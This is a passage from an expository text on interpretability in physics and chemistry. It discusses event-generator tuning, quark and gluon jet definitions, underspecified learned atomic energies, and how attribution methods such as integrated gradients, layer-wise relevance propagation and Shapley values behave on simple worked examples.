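Baydin and colleagues approximated these probabilities with probabilistic programming, which treats a program with random choices as a statistical model. They redirected Sherpa's requests for random numbers to a second program, which could record or choose each number. Each request included a label for its place in the code, so the researchers could trace each inferred step to a particular process in the simulator.

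Baydin and colleagues tested the method on simulated decays of the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron that is important in studies of the Higgs boson. A standard sampling method took 115 hours for one event. It repeatedly changes some of the simulator's choices, reruns the simulator and decides whether to keep the change. Baydin and colleagues then trained a neural network on three million recorded runs to propose choices likely to lead to a given observation, and weighted each run to correct for biases in the proposals. This took less than 30 minutes and gave results that agreed well with those of the slow method. The network ran on 20 machines and the slow method on one, so the saving in total computing was about elevenfold. Training took another two days on 32 machines, so it is worthwhile only for someone with many events to analyse.

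In one test, the tau had decayed into a neutrino and three kaons, a very rare decay that can look much like the common one into a neutrino and a single pion. Both methods gave the pion decay most of the probability and the kaon decay a little, which was the right inference from the evidence even though the kaon decay had occurred. Many different sequences of unobserved events can produce similar signals, and in those cases an analyst can only give the probability of each.

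A companion paper, *Etalumis* (Baydin, Shao and colleagues, 2019), scaled up the training to 15 million recorded runs and 1,024 nodes of a supercomputer. The team planned to go on to Higgs decays, a detailed Geant detector simulation and a full analysis like those that experiments carry out on real collisions. Physicists who only want to know $\theta$ can instead train a surrogate that approximates the likelihood, or the ratio of two likelihoods, without reconstructing the hidden steps.

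The method explains an event in terms of the simulator, so the explanation can be no more accurate than the simulator's description of nature. This is a minor problem for tau decays, whose rates physicists have measured. It would be a serious one for a jet, because the same observation would yield a history of breaking strings in Pythia and of decaying clusters in Herwig. Gras and colleagues point out that even the shower is semi-classical and omits some quantum effects, so its sequence of emissions may have no physical meaning outside that approximation.

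### What a good fit leaves open

According to *Challenges for QCD theory* (2013), the key assumption of tuning is that the generators contain the correct physics, and that good tunes therefore exist. Tuning thus starts by assuming that the mechanism is right, and a successful fit is weak evidence for this assumption if a different mechanism would have fitted as well.

Consider a toy generator with two parameters: the number of gluons that a quark emits, and the number of hadrons that each gluon turns into. An experiment that counts only the hadrons measures the product of the two. The settings (2, 15) and (3, 10) both give 30 hadrons, so repeating the measurement could not distinguish them, although the shower produces a different number of gluons in each. Measuring quarks with more energy might distinguish them. If the added energy makes a quark emit one extra gluon, the first setting predicts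 45 hadrons and the second 40.

Gras and colleagues found something similar in real generators. They simulated jets from electron-positron collisions in seven programs and measured how widely each jet's energy was spread around its axis. In Herwig, Sherpa and a third program, Deductor, the shower often emitted nothing, and the whole spread came from hadronisation. In Pythia and its relative Vincia, the shower alone produced much more of the spread. After hadronisation, all seven gave similar results for jets that started from quarks. Part of the contrast arises because the programs stop their showers at different energies, and Gras and colleagues warn that only the final hadrons are physically comparable. Physicists can therefore learn little from the final agreement about how much of the spread comes from the shower and how much from hadronisation.

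The programs agreed on quark jets largely because developers had tuned most of them to data from LEP, an earlier electron–positron collider, which constrain such jets tightly. Their predictions differed more for gluon jets, where the data were much weaker. So generators with different internal mechanisms matched where developers had fitted them to data and diverged elsewhere, as the two settings of the toy generator do.

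The string and cluster models are hard to tell apart for the same reason. Each describes much of the data once physicists have tuned it. When Gras and colleagues replaced clusters with strings in the program Dire and kept the same shower, the predicted difference between quark and gluon jets grew only modestly. Neither model has a single set of parameter values that is best for everything. In *A B-factory continuum retune of PYTHIA 8 hadronization parameters* (2026), a new tune of the string model gave the best match to one set of data on baryons (hadrons made of three quarks), while an older tune did better overall on a set of mesons (hadrons made of a quark and an antiquark).

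A reasonable argument for taking the models more seriously is that hadronisation is, to a good approximation, universal, as Buckley and colleagues stress. A given system of coloured particles turns into hadrons in the same way however it arose, so a model tuned on one data set can predict results at new energies and in new types of collision. A successful prediction of this kind is stronger evidence than a fit, because nobody adjusted the parameters to match the new data. But unless the string and cluster models make different predictions, the success supports what they have in common more than it supports either one.

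### Quark jets and gluon jets

These problems also affect jet taggers, through their training labels. A gluon has more colour charge than a quark. In the simplest approximation it radiates 9/4 times as much, so its jet tends to be broader and contain more particles. The label is easy to assign in a generator because the program records which quark or gluon left the hard scattering. But a real jet consists only of colourless hadrons, and the shower can turn a quark–antiquark pair into a quark, an antiquark and a gluon in one step, so it may be unclear which particle a jet belongs to. *Data-driven extraction of the substructure of quark and gluon jets* (2022) uses the generator's label as a rough benchmark but calls it "both ill-defined and not measurable".

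Gras and colleagues list eight possible definitions of a quark jet, roughly from the worst defined to the best. They suspect that most experimenters at the collider use the third-worst, the particle that starts the shower. They prefer to define a region of measurable jet properties in which quark jets are more common by some reasonable, if ambiguous, criterion. They argue that this ambiguity doesn't make the distinction between quark and gluon jets meaningless. The word "jet" is also ambiguous because different algorithms group the same hadrons differently, so physicists state which algorithm they used.

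The generators' disagreement has practical consequences for tagging. To compare them, Gras and colleagues used the separation

$$\Delta=\frac12\int\frac{\big(p_q(\lambda)-p_g(\lambda)\big)^2}{p_q(\lambda)+p_g(\lambda)}\,d\lambda,$$

where $p_q$ and $p_g$ are the distributions of a jet property $\lambda$ for quark and gluon jets. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Modest differences in the distributions added up to large differences in $\Delta$, with Pythia the most optimistic about telling the jets apart and Herwig the least. Some individual settings mattered a great deal. Switching off colour reconnection, which rearranges the colour links between particles before hadrons form, raised the separation dramatically in Herwig. Preventing gluons from splitting into quarks raised it in Pythia but slightly lowered it in Herwig. Developers have since worked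 on Herwig's description of these jets, so the 2017 figures do not describe current versions. They do show that someone who correctly explains what a tagger learned from one generator may be describing that generator's settings, much as an explanation of the octane network could describe a faulty density functional.

Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2018), in *An operational definition of quark and gluon jets*, proposed a definition that needs no labels. It builds on *On the Topic of Jets* (2018), which borrowed a technique for finding the themes in a collection of documents. The analyst takes two samples of jets, one richer in quark jets than the other. Jets produced together with a Z boson can serve as sample 1, and jets from events with two jets as sample 2. If $p_1(x)$ and $p_2(x)$ are the distributions of measured jet properties in the samples, the analyst finds the smallest value of each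 ratio,

$$\kappa_{12}=\min_x\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)},\qquad \kappa_{21}=\min_x\frac{p_2(x)}{p_1(x)},$$

and defines the quark and gluon distributions as

$$p_q=\frac{p_1-\kappa_{12}\,p_2}{1-\kappa_{12}},\qquad p_g=\frac{p_2-\kappa_{21}\,p_1}{1-\kappa_{21}}.$$

To see why this works, suppose that both samples are mixtures of quark and gluon jets, and that some values of $x$ occur only in gluon jets. At those values, $p_1/p_2$ equals the gluon share of sample 1 divided by that of sample 2. Subtracting that multiple of $p_2$ from $p_1$ removes the gluon jets and leaves only quark jets. The same argument with the samples exchanged isolates the gluon jets.

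Komiske and colleagues tested the definition on a million simulated jets of each kind from Pythia. According to Pythia's labels, the quark shares of the two samples were 86.3 and 49.8 per cent, which imply $\kappa_{12}=0.137/0.502\approx0.27$ and $\kappa_{21}=0.498/0.863\approx0.58$. An analyst without the labels can measure the two ratios and calculate the first sample's quark share as $(1-\kappa_{12})/(1-\kappa_{12}\kappa_{21})$. Ratios measured from the number of particles in a jet gave shares close to Pythia's, but ratios measured from the jet's mass did not. In the simplest approximation, every mass is at least 4/9 as probable for a quark jet as for a gluon jet, so no mass is unique to gluon jets.

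Neural networks trained only to tell the two samples apart were the most robust choice, and in many cases came within about one per cent of Pythia's shares. Their opacity hardly matters here, because the analyst uses the output only as an estimate of the ratio $p_1/p_2$. Analysts can then also calibrate a tagger on collision data without generator labels.

The definition applies to whole distributions, so it can give an individual jet at most a probability of being a quark jet. It also makes the two categories look like pure components of a mixture, whether or not such components exist in nature, and a different pair of samples could yield somewhat different "quark jets". Komiske and colleagues suggest testing this by measuring how much of a third sample the two distributions can account for.

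In *Disentangling Quarks and Gluons with CMS Open Data*, Komiske, Kryhin and Thaler (2022) applied the approach to about two million real jets that the CMS detector recorded in 2011. One sample contained jets near the middle of the detector, and the other contained jets closer to the beam. The detector measures these differently, which creates false differences between the samples, so they first had to use simulation to correct for its effects. After they allowed for different proportions of quark jets, the extracted distributions were comparable to those from Pythia. They did not fully study systematic errors, and they note that the result still depends on the algorithm used to extract the two categories.

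## Why are trained neural networks hard to interpret?

Training sets the weights of a neural network, whereas people write every line of an event generator. The trained network is still a formula that anyone with the file can inspect. Gambhir and colleagues compare reading it to predicting the output of a pseudo-random number generator, which is possible in principle because the rule is fixed, but hopeless in practice. The formula's length only partly explains the difficulty, since some of the same problems appear in models short enough to write on one line.

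### What a single weight stands for

In Newton's theory, the Moon accelerates towards the Earth at a rate $a = GM/r^2$, where $M$ is the Earth's mass, $r$ is the distance between the two bodies, and $G$ sets the strength of gravity. The formula as a whole describes their attraction. Freiesleben and colleagues call a model of this kind "elementwise representational", because every variable, relation and parameter in it represents something in the phenomenon. Astronomers can therefore tell from the formula that doubling the Earth's mass would double the acceleration, and they can include the Sun by adding a term without changing the old one.

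A part of a scientific model has its meaning only in the context of the rest of the model, so a fitted $M$ is the Earth's mass only if gravity falls with the square of the distance. Many scientific models also contain an element that represents nothing in particular, such as a noise term that stands in for whatever the model leaves out.

The network that predicts pupils' mathematics grades, by contrast, has weight matrices with 31 rows and 31 columns, or 961 numbers each. Increasing one of these numbers might raise the predicted grade, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the others. The network's layout is no more informative, because developers choose it for accurate predictions. Some training techniques even discourage units from taking on separate meanings. Dropout, for example, switches off random units during training so that the network cannot depend on any one of them.

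A single weight can mean little on its own, because different weights can produce the same predictions. Suppose a unit multiplies its input $x$ by $w$, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies the outcome by $v$. Its contribution is $v\max(0, wx)$. If $w$ is positive, only the product $vw$ affects the prediction. For positive $x$, the weights $w=2$ and $v=3$ give $6x$, as do $w=6$ and $v=1$, or $w=0.01$ and $v=600$. All three pairs give zero for any other $x$, so no amount of data could distinguish them.

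Freiesleben and colleagues doubt the claim, made by some researchers, that a close enough look will show what units or groups of units represent. They cite a unit in an image-recognition network that responds strongly to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Changing a unit associated with some concept also generally doesn't change the prediction as one would expect if the unit represented that concept. Most of this evidence comes from images, so it is a weak guide to networks trained on molecules or particle jets, and researchers have since developed tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate concepts that are mixed together in a unit. Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that a network represents the world only as a whole. Its complete function from inputs to outputs approximates something real, such as the average grade of pupils with given characteristics. An analyst can still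 study that function. Wetzel and colleagues call this functional interpretation, as opposed to mechanistic interpretation, which follows the network's individual operations.

### Many models fit equally well

Studying the whole function works best if the data determine what the function is, and often they do not. The statistician Leo Breiman drew attention to this in 2001. He called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) credits Breiman with bringing the term into modelling. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the set of good models as all those whose error is within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best,

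$$\{\,f : L(f)\le(1+\varepsilon)\,L(f_{\text{best}})\,\},$$

where $L$ is the measure of error. Breiman was not thinking only of opaque models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his example of two statisticians who fit different conventional models to the same data and come away with "different pictures of nature's mechanism".

Suppose a chemist predicts a molecular property from two descriptors, $a$ and $b$, which are numbers computed from a molecule's structure. In every training molecule, $a$ happens to equal $b$, and the property is twice their common value. At least three simple models fit these data perfectly. The table gives each model's output for two molecules. For the first molecule, it also gives the credit assigned to each input, calculated as the input times its coefficient.

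| Model | Output at $a=3$, $b=3$ | Credit to $a$ and $b$ | Output at $a=3$, $b=1$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $2a$ | 6 | 6 and 0 | 6 |
| $2b$ | 6 | 0 and 6 | 2 |
| $a+b$ | 6 | 3 and 3 | 4 |

All three explanations of the first output correctly describe their models, but they can't all be correct about the molecule, and the training data give no reason to prefer any of them. The usual test, on examples held back from training, doesn't help if those examples come from the same collection, because $a$ equals $b$ in them too. Machine-learning researchers call this underspecification. The models give different predictions only for a molecule such as the one in the last column, where a measurement could rule out at least two of them. The octane isomers are a milder case, since the counts of methyl groups and carbon pairs are correlated but not equal.

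In practice, the training method determines the result. If it penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, as many methods do, the result is $a+b$, for which the sum is 2 rather than 4. If it penalises the number of inputs used, the result is $2a$ or $2b$. Such a tendency is called an inductive bias. If a chemist reported that both descriptors matter equally, that finding would come from the penalty. This is easy to spot with two descriptors, but a network may have thousands of inputs, and its users seldom know which combinations never varied independently in the training data.

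If many different models predict about equally well, some of them may be simple. According to the essay on Breiman, very sparse models do about as well as complicated ones for most problems with tabular data and noisy outcomes, so scientists could use a readable model instead. This is good advice for many data sets, but it may not extend to computed molecular energies, which contain little noise and depend on the positions of many atoms. A simple model can also be the wrong one. In the table, $2a$ uses fewer inputs than $a+b$, but that is no evidence that $b$ has no effect.

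### Atomic energies in learned potentials

Two models can make identical predictions but have different internal quantities. The best-studied case is machine-learned potentials, which calculate a material's total energy by adding up an energy for each atom. Developers train them on total energies and often on forces, which measure how the total changes as an atom moves. The training data usually contain no atomic energies, and no experiment could supply them. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) notes that such local quantities do not correspond to anything observable. Researchers still use them to judge which parts of a complex material are stable.

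Take gallium arsenide, and suppose that every training structure has as many gallium atoms as arsenic atoms. Add an energy $c$ to each gallium atom and subtract it from each arsenic atom. The total changes by

$$c\,(N_{\text{Ga}}-N_{\text{As}})=0.$$

The forces do not change either, because they depend only on the total. So the potential is equally accurate for any value of $c$.

Early work was optimistic about this. *Quantum-chemical insights from interpretable atomistic neural networks* (2018) reported that two kinds of network divided the energy consistently, and that maps derived from the atomic contributions resembled chemical concepts such as electronegativity and aromaticity. Chong, Grasselli and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Local Predictions in Atomistic Machine Learning Models*, later found a way to measure how firmly the training data fix each contribution. In effect, they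 push one atomic energy away from its fitted value by an amount $\epsilon$, let the rest of the model readjust, and see how much the training error grows:

$$L(\epsilon)\approx L_0+\tfrac12 R\,\epsilon^2 .$$

If the local prediction rigidity $R$ is large, the energy assigned to an atom cannot change without spoiling the model's fit. If $R$ is near zero, changes in the energies of other atoms can compensate, so the value is arbitrary.

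For gallium arsenide with equal proportions of the two elements, $R$ was low for every atom, and Chong and colleagues describe the division of energy between the elements as close to completely arbitrary. Replacing a tenth of the training structures with ones in a different ratio, or with pure gallium or pure arsenic, largely fixed this. The division was also arbitrary in amorphous carbon when every training structure contained equal numbers of atoms with three neighbours, as in graphite, and with four, as in diamond. Swapping a single structure for a diamond crystal made the energies of both types more robust. Every atom in diamond has identical surroundings, so each must receive an equal share of the total energy, which fixes the energy of the four-neighbour atoms.

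Those tests used simpler models than neural networks. In *Prediction rigidities for data-driven chemistry*, Chong, Bigi and colleagues (2024) extended them to three neural potentials, including the widely used PaiNN and MACE. They retrained each one ten times on samples of its data and compared the resulting atomic energies. The energies varied most for the atoms with low rigidity, so the measure seems to work for networks too. However, it only indicates whether retrained models will agree, and they could agree on a division of the energy that has no physical significance.

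Checking whether a network has divided the total energy correctly among atoms requires a reference. Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Atomic energy mapping of neural network potential*, found one in silicon, where the atoms of a perfect crystal must share its energy equally. They trained networks on simulations of a thin slab at 100 kelvin. The total energy was accurate to 0.3 millielectronvolts per atom, but only because larger errors cancelled: the average energies of the interior and surface atoms were off by −108 and +76 millielectronvolts (100 millielectronvolts is about 2.3 kilocalories per mole). At 1,000 kelvin the atoms moved more, so the training data included surroundings intermediate between interior and surface. These linked the energies of the two groups, and the errors shrank to about the size of the error in the total.

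Yoo and colleagues also showed that dividing the energy wrongly among atoms can do harm. They trained networks on a silicon crystal that vibrated inside a box of fixed volume. Whenever some atoms had more room, others had less, so a network could add any energy proportional to an atom's local volume without affecting the total. The networks were correct at the training volume but badly wrong when the whole crystal expanded or contracted. As with the two descriptors, the training data left a coefficient undetermined because one quantity, here the total volume, never varied. Training on simulations in which the box could change size mostly solved the problem. In another test, on a cluster of 239 silicon atoms, the error in the total energy levelled off after about 100 passes through the data while the atomic energies were still improving, so developers who watched only the total error would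 have stopped training too early.

An atom's learned energy is harder to check in a molecule than in a crystal, because quantum chemists have several ways to define it. One scheme, Interacting Quantum Atoms, divides the electron density into atoms and assigns an energy to each atom and each pair of atoms. In *Diagnosing Latent Energy Decomposition in Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials via Interacting Quantum Atoms*, Shimamura and Nomura (2026) trained a potential with the same two kinds of term on small organic molecules. When they trained it only on total energies and forces, its atomic terms differed from the scheme's values by 12.3 electronvolts on average. For one carbon atom, it gave −5.0 electronvolts where the scheme gives +16.9. When they also trained it on the scheme's atomic energies, the average error fell to 0.2 electronvolts and the forces were about as accurate as before.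 The pair terms also moved much closer to the scheme's values, although they weren't trained on them directly, but were still off by about 2 electronvolts.

Both versions fitted the totals about equally well, but not closely. The typical error was over 0.9 electronvolts per molecule, or more than 20 kilocalories per mole, so the experiment does not show how much freedom a highly accurate potential would have in dividing the energy. The extra training also does not show that the scheme is the right one, and Shimamura and Nomura say that no division is unique without an additional rule. The dispute over ethane arose for the same reason, but each side there could state its rule, whereas nobody chose the rule by which an ordinary potential divides the energy.

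Sometimes a network trained only on total energies does divide them among the atoms in a recognised way. In *Emergence of Accurate Atomic Energies from Machine Learned Noble Gas Potentials*, Uhlig, Tovey and Holm (2024) trained networks of many sizes on the total energies of liquid argon, liquid krypton and a mixture of the two. Networks of every size could fit the totals. The smaller ones also reproduced the pattern of atomic energies from a quantum-chemical scheme reasonably well, while the larger ones assigned atomic energies more arbitrarily. The smaller networks were also better at predicting a liquid they had not been trained on. However, even with such simple liquids, the networks did worse on the mixture than on the pure elements.

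### Do networks differ from simulators only in size?

Gambhir and colleagues take as an axiom that machine-learned models are no different from classical ones "except in size". Both are functions with parameters fitted to data. They concede that Newton's laws or the Standard Model of particle physics feel different because physical principles determine their form, but they treat this as a difference in how interpretable and explainable the models are.

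Much of the evidence supports them. Equally good models also occur outside machine learning. For example, the string and cluster models of hadronisation both fit much of the collision data. Simulators also contain internal quantities that the data do not determine, such as how much of a quark jet's spread comes from the shower. But these cases are also evidence against size as the explanation. The models in the table have at most two terms, and gallium arsenide's arbitrary constant appears in simple models as well as in networks. Uhlig and colleagues' result suggests only that size makes such ambiguity worse.

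The axiom is least convincing about the meaning of the parts. An event generator is far too long for anyone to follow a whole run, but its programmers wrote each part to do a stated job. Gambhir and colleagues give the similar example of a QCD calculation carried to ten loops (a very high order of approximation). Its integrals are nearly impossible to evaluate, but physicists can still say how the result depends on the strong coupling because they know the theory it came from. A network's weights come with no such statement of assumptions, and making the network smaller would not supply one. Even in a network with a single unit, the weights $w$ and $v$ are interchangeable.

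Physicists who doubt a generator's model of hadronisation can swap in the rival model, as Gras and colleagues did, and see which predictions change. They can identify the alternatives from the generator's assumptions. With a neural network, researchers usually have to discover the alternatives by retraining it or by finding inputs on which equally good versions disagree.

Freiesleben and colleagues seem to be right that there is a difference in kind, but it does not exactly match the division between trained and classical models. A linear regression is trained, yet each of its coefficients has a meaning. Some of an event generator's parameters, meanwhile, behave somewhat like a neural network's weights. If a hadronisation setting has been tuned to compensate for an error in the shower model, it no longer represents what its name suggests.

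## What do post-hoc explanation methods compute?

Even when a network's individual weights reveal little, an analyst can study how its output depends on its inputs. Most post-hoc methods turn this dependence into attributions, one number for each input. Different methods use different formulas, which can give different attributions even for a two-input model simple enough for anyone to understand.

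Suppose a detector reads $a=s+b$, the sum of a signal $s$ and a background $b$, while a separate monitor reads only $b$. The signal and background are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The model $f(a,b)=a-b$ predicts the signal from the two readings without error. In one event, the signal is 2 and the background is 3, so the detector reads 5, the monitor reads 3, and the model outputs 2. The table lists what the main explanation methods give for this event.

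| Method | Question it answers | Detector | Monitor |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Gradient | How fast does the output change if this reading alone changes slightly? | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | How much does this reading contribute as both readings grow from zero to their actual values? | 5 | −3 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | How much of the output comes back to this reading when one divides it up layer by layer? | 5 | −3 |
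| Shapley values, zero baseline | How much does the output change, on average, when this reading replaces a zero? | 5 | −3 |
| Shapley values, conditional | How much does the expected output change, on average, when one learns this reading? | 2.25 | −0.25 |
| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change in the readings that brings the output to zero? | 5 → 4 | 3 → 4 |

### Gradients and integrated gradients

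The gradient is the set of slopes $\partial f/\partial x_i$, one for each input $x_i$. Each slope depends on the units of its input. If the monitor recorded only a third of the background, the exact model would be $a-3m$, where $m$ is the monitor's reading, and the monitor's slope would be −3 instead of −1. Analysts often multiply each slope by the value of its input, which removes this dependence. The products are 5 and −3 in either case.

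A slope also describes the function only near the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The analyst moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the slopes on the way:

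$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt .$$

In the flat example, the slope is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the attribution to $x$ is $2\times\tfrac12=1$. The attributions always add up to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness. A sum over 20 to 300 steps usually approximates the integral well enough.

In the detector example, the slopes are constant, so a baseline of zero gives attributions of 5 for the detector and −3 for the monitor. A physicist might prefer to compare the event with one that has the same background but no signal, in which both instruments read 3. The attributions are then 2 for the detector and 0 for the monitor, although the model and the total of 2 are unchanged. An attribution from this method is therefore incomplete unless the analyst states the baseline.

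Choosing a path is harder for molecules. Esders, Schnake and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Atomic Interactions in Molecules as Learned by Neural Networks* that every point on the path should be physically meaningful, because otherwise the method relies on the model's behaviour for unphysical arrangements of atoms. The path could follow a molecule as it relaxes from one shape into another, but that path may be unknown, or there may be several.

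### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced a method that needs neither a baseline nor a path. The analyst starts with the output and divides it among the units in the layer below. Each of those units then passes its share, called its relevance, down to the units that feed it, until everything has reached the inputs. The total must stay the same at every layer:

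$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_k R_k^{(l+1)}=\sum_j R_j^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)} ,$$

where $R_j^{(l)}$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in layer $l$. The basic rule divides each unit's relevance in proportion to what it received from below:

$$R_j^{(l)}=\sum_k\frac{z_{jk}}{\sum_{j'}z_{j'k}}\,R_k^{(l+1)} .$$

Here $z_{jk}$ is the output of unit $j$ multiplied by the weight connecting it to unit $k$. The detector model is a network with a single unit, which receives 5 from the detector and −3 from the monitor. The relevance to share out is 2, so the detector gets $\tfrac52\times2=5$ and the monitor gets $-\tfrac32\times2=-3$.

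Bach and colleagues acknowledge that conservation alone does not single out one answer or guarantee a meaningful one. An analyst could divide the output in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. That gives 1.25 and 0.75, which also add up to 2 but wrongly suggest that the monitor's reading raised the output. The basic rule avoids this mistake, but it divides by zero when the contributions cancel, as they would in an event with no signal. Researchers have since devised many variants.

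Sundararajan and colleagues object that the result can depend on how a network carries out a computation. Their example fits an instrument that responds only to a signal greater than 1, with $f=\max(0,\,a-1-b)$ for positive readings. One network computes this in a single step. Another computes $\max(0,a-1)$, subtracts $b$, and replaces any negative result with 0. The two always give the same output, which is 1 when $a=3$ and $b=1$. For these readings, the basic rule attributes 1.5 to $a$ and −0.5 to $b$ in the single-step network, but 2 and −1 in the other. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The basic rule's dependence on the network's structure is a fault if the question is about the function that the network computes. Esders and colleagues see an advantage in using that structure, because it lets them analyse a molecule without inventing a path.

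### Shapley values

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the gains of a joint venture fairly among its partners. To apply it to a model, the analyst treats the inputs as the partners, reveals them one at a time, records how much each changes the result, and averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

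Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $v(S)$ is the result when only the inputs in $S$ are known. A model cannot run with missing inputs, so the analyst has to decide what to substitute for the unknown ones.

One choice is to replace missing inputs with zero. The model then gives 5 from the detector alone, −3 from the monitor alone and 2 from both. The detector adds 5 and the monitor subtracts 3 in either order, so their Shapley values are 5 and −3. The popular software package SHAP usually replaces missing inputs with values drawn from the data, regardless of the known inputs. Chen and colleagues note that for a linear model, an input's Shapley value is then its coefficient times its difference from its mean. Both means are 0 here, so the Shapley values are again 5 and −3.

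The other main choice is the expected output given the known inputs, $v(S)=\mathbb E[f\mid x_S]$. If only the detector's reading of 5 is known, the expected output is 2.5, because signal and background contribute equally to the reading on average. If only the monitor's reading is known, the expected output is 0, because the background carries no information about the signal. Averaging over the two orders gives

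$$\phi_a=\tfrac12\big[(2.5-0)+(2-0)\big]=2.25,\qquad \phi_b=\tfrac12\big[(0-0)+(2-2.5)\big]=-0.25 .$$

These values also add up to 2. The monitor gets a small negative credit because it shows slightly more background than expected from the detector's reading. If the signal had been 4, the detector would have read 7, and the monitor's credit for the same reading of 3 would have been +0.25.

Shapley values can differ from integrated gradients even when both use a zero baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$, which could represent the amount of product from a reaction that uses equal moles of two reagents. With 1 mole of the first and 3 of the second, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first, the limiting reagent. Shapley values give each reagent half, because neither yields anything without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring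 one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

Specialists also disagree about how to fill in values for omitted inputs. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recounts, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum argued that conditional expectations confuse association with causation, and recommended breaking the correlations between inputs in almost all cases. Aas, Jullum and Løland took the opposite position for risk management, arguing that breaking the correlations tests the model on combinations of inputs that never occur, which can produce implausibly large attributions for highly correlated inputs. The survey also cites a catalogue of four different quantities called Shapley values.

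### Masking atoms and finding counterfactuals

Masking is simpler. The analyst hides an input and records how much the output changes. Setting the monitor's reading to zero changes the output from 2 to 5, so the monitor's effect was −3. But a detector reading of 5 with no background requires a signal five standard deviations above average, which happens about once in 3.5 million events. This is harmless for the formula $a-b$, but for a network it means judging the monitor by how the model behaves where there were almost no training data.

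In chemistry, masking usually gives a network an input unlike anything in its training set. Many networks represent a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points, bonds as links, and a list of numbers that describes each atom. The usual way to mask an atom is to set its numbers to zero and leave its links in place. This leaves an atom of no element bonded to its neighbours, in a molecule that no chemist could make. *Enhancing Chemical Explainability Through Counterfactual Masking* (Janisiów, Kochańczyk and colleagues, 2025) adds that the remaining links still reveal the size and shape of the part that was supposed to be hidden.

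In counterfactual masking, an attribution method identifies the important atoms, and a program removes them and records where they were attached. A generator fills the gap with chemically plausible fragments, and the analyst compares the original prediction with the average prediction for the new molecules. The method has been tried with two generators. CReM takes fragments from a database of known compounds and uses only those that occur there in the same surroundings. DiffLinker builds fragments atom by atom in three dimensions, and some of its molecules are invalid.

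To test the approach, Janisiów and colleagues trained a network to predict solubility and chose pairs of molecules that share a fragment but have very different predicted solubilities. They then masked everything outside the shared fragment. If masking hid those parts completely, the two predictions would be the same.

| Average difference between the two predictions | Parts attached at one point | Parts attached at several points |
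|---|---:|---:|
| No masking | 2.81 | 2.52 |
| Zeroed atoms | 2.08 | 1.60 |
| Fragments from CReM | 1.68 | 1.32 |

Plausible fragments did better than zeros, but more than half of the original difference remained. CReM produced valid molecules for only 88 per cent of the pairs in the first column and 53 per cent in the second, so its averages cover fewer pairs than the others.

Conditional Shapley values do something close to averaging over plausible replacements. In the detector example, hiding the monitor and filling in likely background values raises the expected output from 2 to 2.5. With these more realistic replacements, the monitor still gets credit, but its effect shrinks from −3 to −0.5.

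The new molecules can also serve as counterfactuals, which are similar inputs for which the model gives a different answer. Janisiów and colleagues replaced the most important fifth of the atoms in each molecule and kept the versions that changed the predicted class, for example from blocking a potassium channel in the heart to not blocking it. A counterfactual is often more useful to a chemist than a map of important atoms because it suggests what to change. However, only the prediction is known to change, and the real molecule might still block the channel.

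The detector example shows that a counterfactual input can differ from what would have happened without a signal. The nearest readings that give an output of zero are 4 and 4, so the counterfactual lowers the detector's reading from 5 to 4 and raises the monitor's from 3 to 4. Without a signal, both readings would have been 3. Adjusting the monitor would change the model's estimate but could not remove a signal that had already arrived.

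### Suppressor variables

The monitor is a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the target by itself but improves the prediction by removing noise from another input. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses almost the same example, with a signal of either −1 or 1, and then derives formulas for a more general version in which the noise in the two inputs is only partly correlated. Gradients, both kinds of Shapley values in the table, counterfactuals and several other popular methods all gave credit to the suppressor. The credit can be large. In an event with a signal of −2 and a background of 3, the detector reads 1, and a zero baseline gives attributions of 1 to the detector and −3 to the monitor.

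Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that this makes the methods unreliable for many of their intended purposes. A physicist who saw the credit given to the monitor might falsely conclude that the background is related to the signal, or that the model had mistakenly learned to rely on background. Their medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may subtract the part due to age, and an attribution would then make old age look protective.

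They also question what it means for a model to "use" an input. When the background rises, both readings rise by the same amount and the output stays the same, so the output is statistically independent of the monitor. Tampering with the monitor alone, however, changes the output by as much as the reading. The model therefore uses the monitor if "use" means that changing the input alone changes the output, but not if it means that the two are statistically dependent.

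A simpler model would not help, because $a-b$ is already as simple as a model can be. The same formula could predict a household's savings from its income and spending. If income and spending varied independently, both would carry information about savings, and neither would be a suppressor. Whether a feature is a suppressor depends on the data, so nobody could tell by inspecting the model alone, however readable it is.

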